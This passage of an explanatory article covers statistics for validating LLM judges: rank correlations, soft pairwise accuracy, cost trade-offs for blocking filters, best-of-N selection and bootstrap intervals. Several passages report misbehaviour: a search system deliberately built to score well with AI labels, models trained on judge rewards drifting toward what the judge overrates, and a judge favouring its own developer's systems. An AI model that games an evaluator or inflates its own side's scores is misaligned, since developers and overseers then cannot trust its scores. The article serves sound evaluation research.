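In one contest with 75 systems, the ranking from AI labels correlated with the human ranking at τ = 0.89. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) removed the 15 weakest systems, and τ fell to 0.84. That works out to about 153 reversed pairs among all 75 systems and 142 among the top 60. So only about 11 of the 1,005 pairs that included a weak system were reversed, roughly 1%, compared with 8% of the rest. One system scored 0.81 with AI labels but 0.63 with human ones.

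A top-weighted correlation counts errors near the top of a ranking more heavily. One example is τ_AP. For each system below first place in the judge's ranking, it calculates the share of higher-ranked systems that people also rank above that system. It then averages these shares, doubles the average and subtracts 1. If a judge ranks ten systems as people do but swaps the top two, τ_AP is 0.78. If it swaps only the bottom two, τ_AP is 0.98. The ordinary τ is 0.96 in both cases.

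*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) applied τ_AP and a similar measure to AI labels for TREC data from 2019 to 2023. Both were clearly lower than τ, so the labels were worst at ordering the top-ranked systems, which developers care about most. This doesn't always happen. In an earlier study with GPT-3.5, *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), the best system stayed in first place. But GPT-3.5's labels distinguished only 65% of systems on one measure, compared with 72% for human labels.

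The judge may also favour systems that resemble it. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* compared search systems built on language models with artificial "oracle" systems, which use the human labels to order their results. The selected oracle systems scored higher on human labels, but AI judges ranked every system built on a language model above them. The human labels were bound to favour systems that used them, but that explains only part of the reversal. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) argues more generally that if a model's output serves as the truth, a system's score measures how close it is to that model.

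A contestant can exploit this on purpose. Rahmani and colleagues cite an experiment by Clarke and Dietz, who built a search system around the method that produced the AI labels. The system consistently scored higher with those labels than with human ones. A τ calculated before anyone enters such a system doesn't show whether the AI labels would rank it correctly.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Reversing two systems matters less when they are practically equal, because people might also reverse them with a new sample of prompts. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson et al., 2024) proposed soft pairwise accuracy to account for this.

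For each pair of systems, the researcher runs a one-sided significance test on the human scores and another on the judge's. A p-value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, near 1 that the second is, and near 0.5 that the scores don't separate them. Then

soft pairwise accuracy = 1 − the average of |p_human − p_judge| over all pairs.

Here is an invented example with three systems:

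| Pair | p from people | p from judge | Difference | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Yes |
| X and Z | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Y and Z | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | No |

Ordinary pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, is 0.67. Soft pairwise accuracy is 1 − 0.49/3, or 0.84. Reversing Y and Z lowers the soft score only slightly, because people couldn't separate them either. The score drops more for X and Z, which the judge orders correctly but without detecting a difference that was clear to people.

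Thompson and colleagues found that the soft version was more stable than the ordinary one when they removed systems or human labels. It also produced fewer ties and more statistically significant differences between evaluators. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), it was the official system-level statistic of the 2024 translation contest.

However, p-values depend on the number of prompts as well as on the systems. Suppose people's 100 labels give a p of 0.20 for a small real difference, and the judge's 10,000 verdicts give 0.001. The judge ranks the systems correctly and has stronger evidence, but it still loses about 0.20. Both tests should therefore use the same items. Even then, the statistic can penalize a judge for being more decisive than people, although Gera and colleagues found that decisiveness is associated with better rankings.

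### Blocking single outputs

When a filter blocks responses one at a time, errors don't cancel. Each missed violation reaches a user, and each false alarm withholds a harmless response. If these errors have fixed costs, the expected cost per response is

cost of a miss × π × (1 − sensitivity) + cost of a false alarm × (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

Let r be the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm. Counting each false alarm as a loss of 1, judge A's total loss on the Meta data is 20r + 133 per 1,000 responses, and judge B's is 36r + 69. Judge A has the lower loss when r is above 4, the ratio found earlier, and judge B has the lower loss when r is below 4. The team could also use no judge and either block nothing, for a loss of 83r, or block everything, for a loss of 917.

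| Cheapest option | If 8.3% of responses are violations | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | r below 1.5 | r below 13 |
| Judge B | 1.5 to 4 | 13 to 36 |
| Judge A | 4 to 39 | 36 to 351 |
| Block everything | Above 39 | Above 351 |

The right-hand column assumes the same sensitivity and specificity. In general, A and B cost the same when

r = (1 − π) / π × (difference in false positive rates) / (difference in sensitivities).

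The second fraction is 0.070 / 0.193, or 0.36, so r is 0.36 times the number of harmless responses per violation.

Raw agreement weights errors as if r were 1, in which case blocking nothing does the least total harm, and Youden's J weights them as if r were 11. A team that considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm (r = 2) should use B, even though A has the higher J.

The better choice also depends on what happens after a flag. If people review every flagged response and release the harmless ones, true detections require reviews too. A requires 196 reviews and misses 20 violations, while B requires 116 and misses 36. A's 80 extra reviews prevent 16 misses, so A is the better choice if preventing a miss is worth more than five reviews. A team rarely knows exactly how to weigh these outcomes, but it only needs to know which row of the table applies to it.

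Phi at the benchmark's prevalence best predicts how well a judge will compare violation rates between models, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for every model.

### Choosing the best of several outputs

Some systems generate N outputs and let a judge pick one. Suppose the judge answers yes or no, and the system picks at random among the outputs with a "yes", or among all of them if there are none. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of picking a good output is

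P × [1 − (1 − π̂)^N] + Q × (1 − π̂)^N,

where P is the share of good outputs among those the judge accepts (its precision) and Q is the share among those it rejects.

Judges E and F, from the other case that Collot and colleagues describe, have a J of 0.225 and 0.200. F finds fewer of the positives but raises no false alarms. Suppose the positive label marks a good output, so that a random pick succeeds 20% of the time:

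| Outputs to choose from | Success with E | Success with F |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.6% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 30% | 29% |
| 16 | 54% | 57% |
| 64 | 71% | 94% |

The best judge depends on N, the number of outputs it chooses from. With two outputs, the gain over a random pick is exactly π(1 − π) × J, so the judge with the higher J is better. With many outputs, the judge will almost always accept at least one, and the success rate approaches the judge's precision, which is 71% for E and 100% for F. Collot and colleagues cite Dorner and others, who found that the shape of the curve relating sensitivity to false positives determines how much this kind of selection improves with N.

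Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a judge that misreads a prompt may misjudge every response to it. Landesberg's experiment showed that a judge can also track the difficulty of prompts well and still choose poorly between responses to the same prompt. A direct test is to have people grade several responses per prompt and calculate how much of the possible improvement the judge's choices achieve.

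Developers also use judges to supply training data or rewards. *Best in Tau@LLMJudge* argues that this calls for high kappa or alpha, because the model learns from individual labels. The argument is plausible, but the contest didn't involve training any models to test it. The closest evidence is a training experiment in which Gondara and colleagues compared scoring formats, not agreement statistics, and detected no difference.

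Agreement on a fixed sample may also be a poor predictor of how well a judge will work in training, because training changes the outputs. A model rewarded for high scores will move towards whatever the judge overrates, much as Clarke and Dietz's search system did. Judging errors that were rare in the validation set can then become common. Developers need to compare the judge's scores with human judgments again on outputs from the trained model.

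### Whether the sample can separate the judges

All these comparisons treat the measured error rates as exact, but A and B's sensitivities come from only 83 violations. A found 63 of them, or 76%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 84%. B found 47, or 57%, with an interval from 46% to 67%. Their specificities are much more certain (within about 2 points), because the sample has 917 harmless responses.

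The slight overlap between the two intervals doesn't mean the difference could easily be luck. Both judges graded the same responses, so the uncertainty in the difference depends on how often one was right where the other was wrong, which the separate tables for A and B don't show. The standard error of the 19-point difference in sensitivity is 4.3 points if A caught everything that B caught, and 8.8 points if the two judges missed completely different violations.

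The same applies to J, which is 0.12 higher for A:

| Overlap between the judges' errors | Standard error of the difference in J | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 0.044 | 2.8 |
| Independent errors | 0.073 | 1.7 |
| None | 0.089 | 1.4 |

The sample could therefore be strong or weak evidence that A has the higher J. A team can find out which by counting the responses in its own data that only one judge got right. Papers that compare judges should report these counts.

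The break-even cost ratio is also uncertain. If errors are independent and the number of false alarms is held fixed, it could be between about 2 and 15. A team with an r of 20 can safely choose A, but one with an r of 5 can't be sure that A is the better choice.

If the true difference in J is 0.12 and the errors are independent, a sample would need about 230 violations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Finding that many would take about 2,800 randomly chosen responses. In the simulation by Collot and colleagues, labels beyond the first 1,000 to 2,000 did little to improve the choice of judge, but most of their judges were far apart. Two versions of a good prompt will usually be closer together than A and B.

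### Resampling prompts, not verdicts

These intervals also assume that the judge's errors on different responses are independent. Suppose the 83 violations came from only 20 prompts, about four from each, and the judge's errors on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5. The variance of its sensitivity would then be about 2.6 times as large (1 + (4.15 − 1) × 0.5). The 83 violations would give only as much information as about 32 independent ones, and the standard error of A's sensitivity would rise from 4.7 to 7.5 points.

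A bootstrap can account for this without an estimate of the correlation:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement, as many as the validation set has.
2. For each prompt drawn, keep all its responses, with the human labels and both judges' verdicts.
3. Calculate the chosen statistic for each judge, and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

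*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a study of search evaluation, resamples whole queries in this way to compare methods on τ. Keeping the two judges' verdicts on each prompt together matters because a hard prompt affects both.

The unit of resampling should match the claim. Rao and Callison-Burch note that resampling individual decisions is appropriate only when the statistic pools all decisions and those decisions are independent. When a rubric's agreement is averaged over criteria, they recommend resampling criteria.

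### Rankings of only a few systems

For τ, the number of systems matters as well as the number of prompts:

| Systems | Pairs | Change in τ from one reversed pair | Standard deviation of τ for a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 15 | 105 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 63 | 1,953 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

A minimum τ of 0.9 requires a perfect ranking of five systems, but allows one reversed pair in a ranking of nine systems and 97 in a ranking of 63. Whether a judge passes could therefore depend on the number of systems in the test.

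Rankings based on human labels can be unstable too. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian legal documents, ranked 15 systems by the share of relevant documents in their top ten results. Rankings based on the AI judges' labels had a τ of 0.79 to 0.87 with the reference ranking. Using one human annotator's labels moved the third-best system to ninth place, partly because relabelling a single document can change a system's score on a query by 10 percentage points.

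Resampling prompts doesn't show how a judge would rank a different set of systems. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the median τ of the five judges was 0.67, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.72, but every resample contained the same nine systems. A judge that favours one developer could do much better or worse with nine other systems.

Individual verdicts can reveal such favouritism when τ can't. The study compared the score each judge gave to a developer's systems with the score from voters, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Flash-Lite's scores for systems from Google, its own developer, were 0.16 higher than the voters'. This error was 0.19 higher than its average error for other developers, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.22. Yet Flash-Lite had one of the two highest values of τ. Voters had already ranked the two Google systems first and fourth, so the bias had little room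 to move them up.
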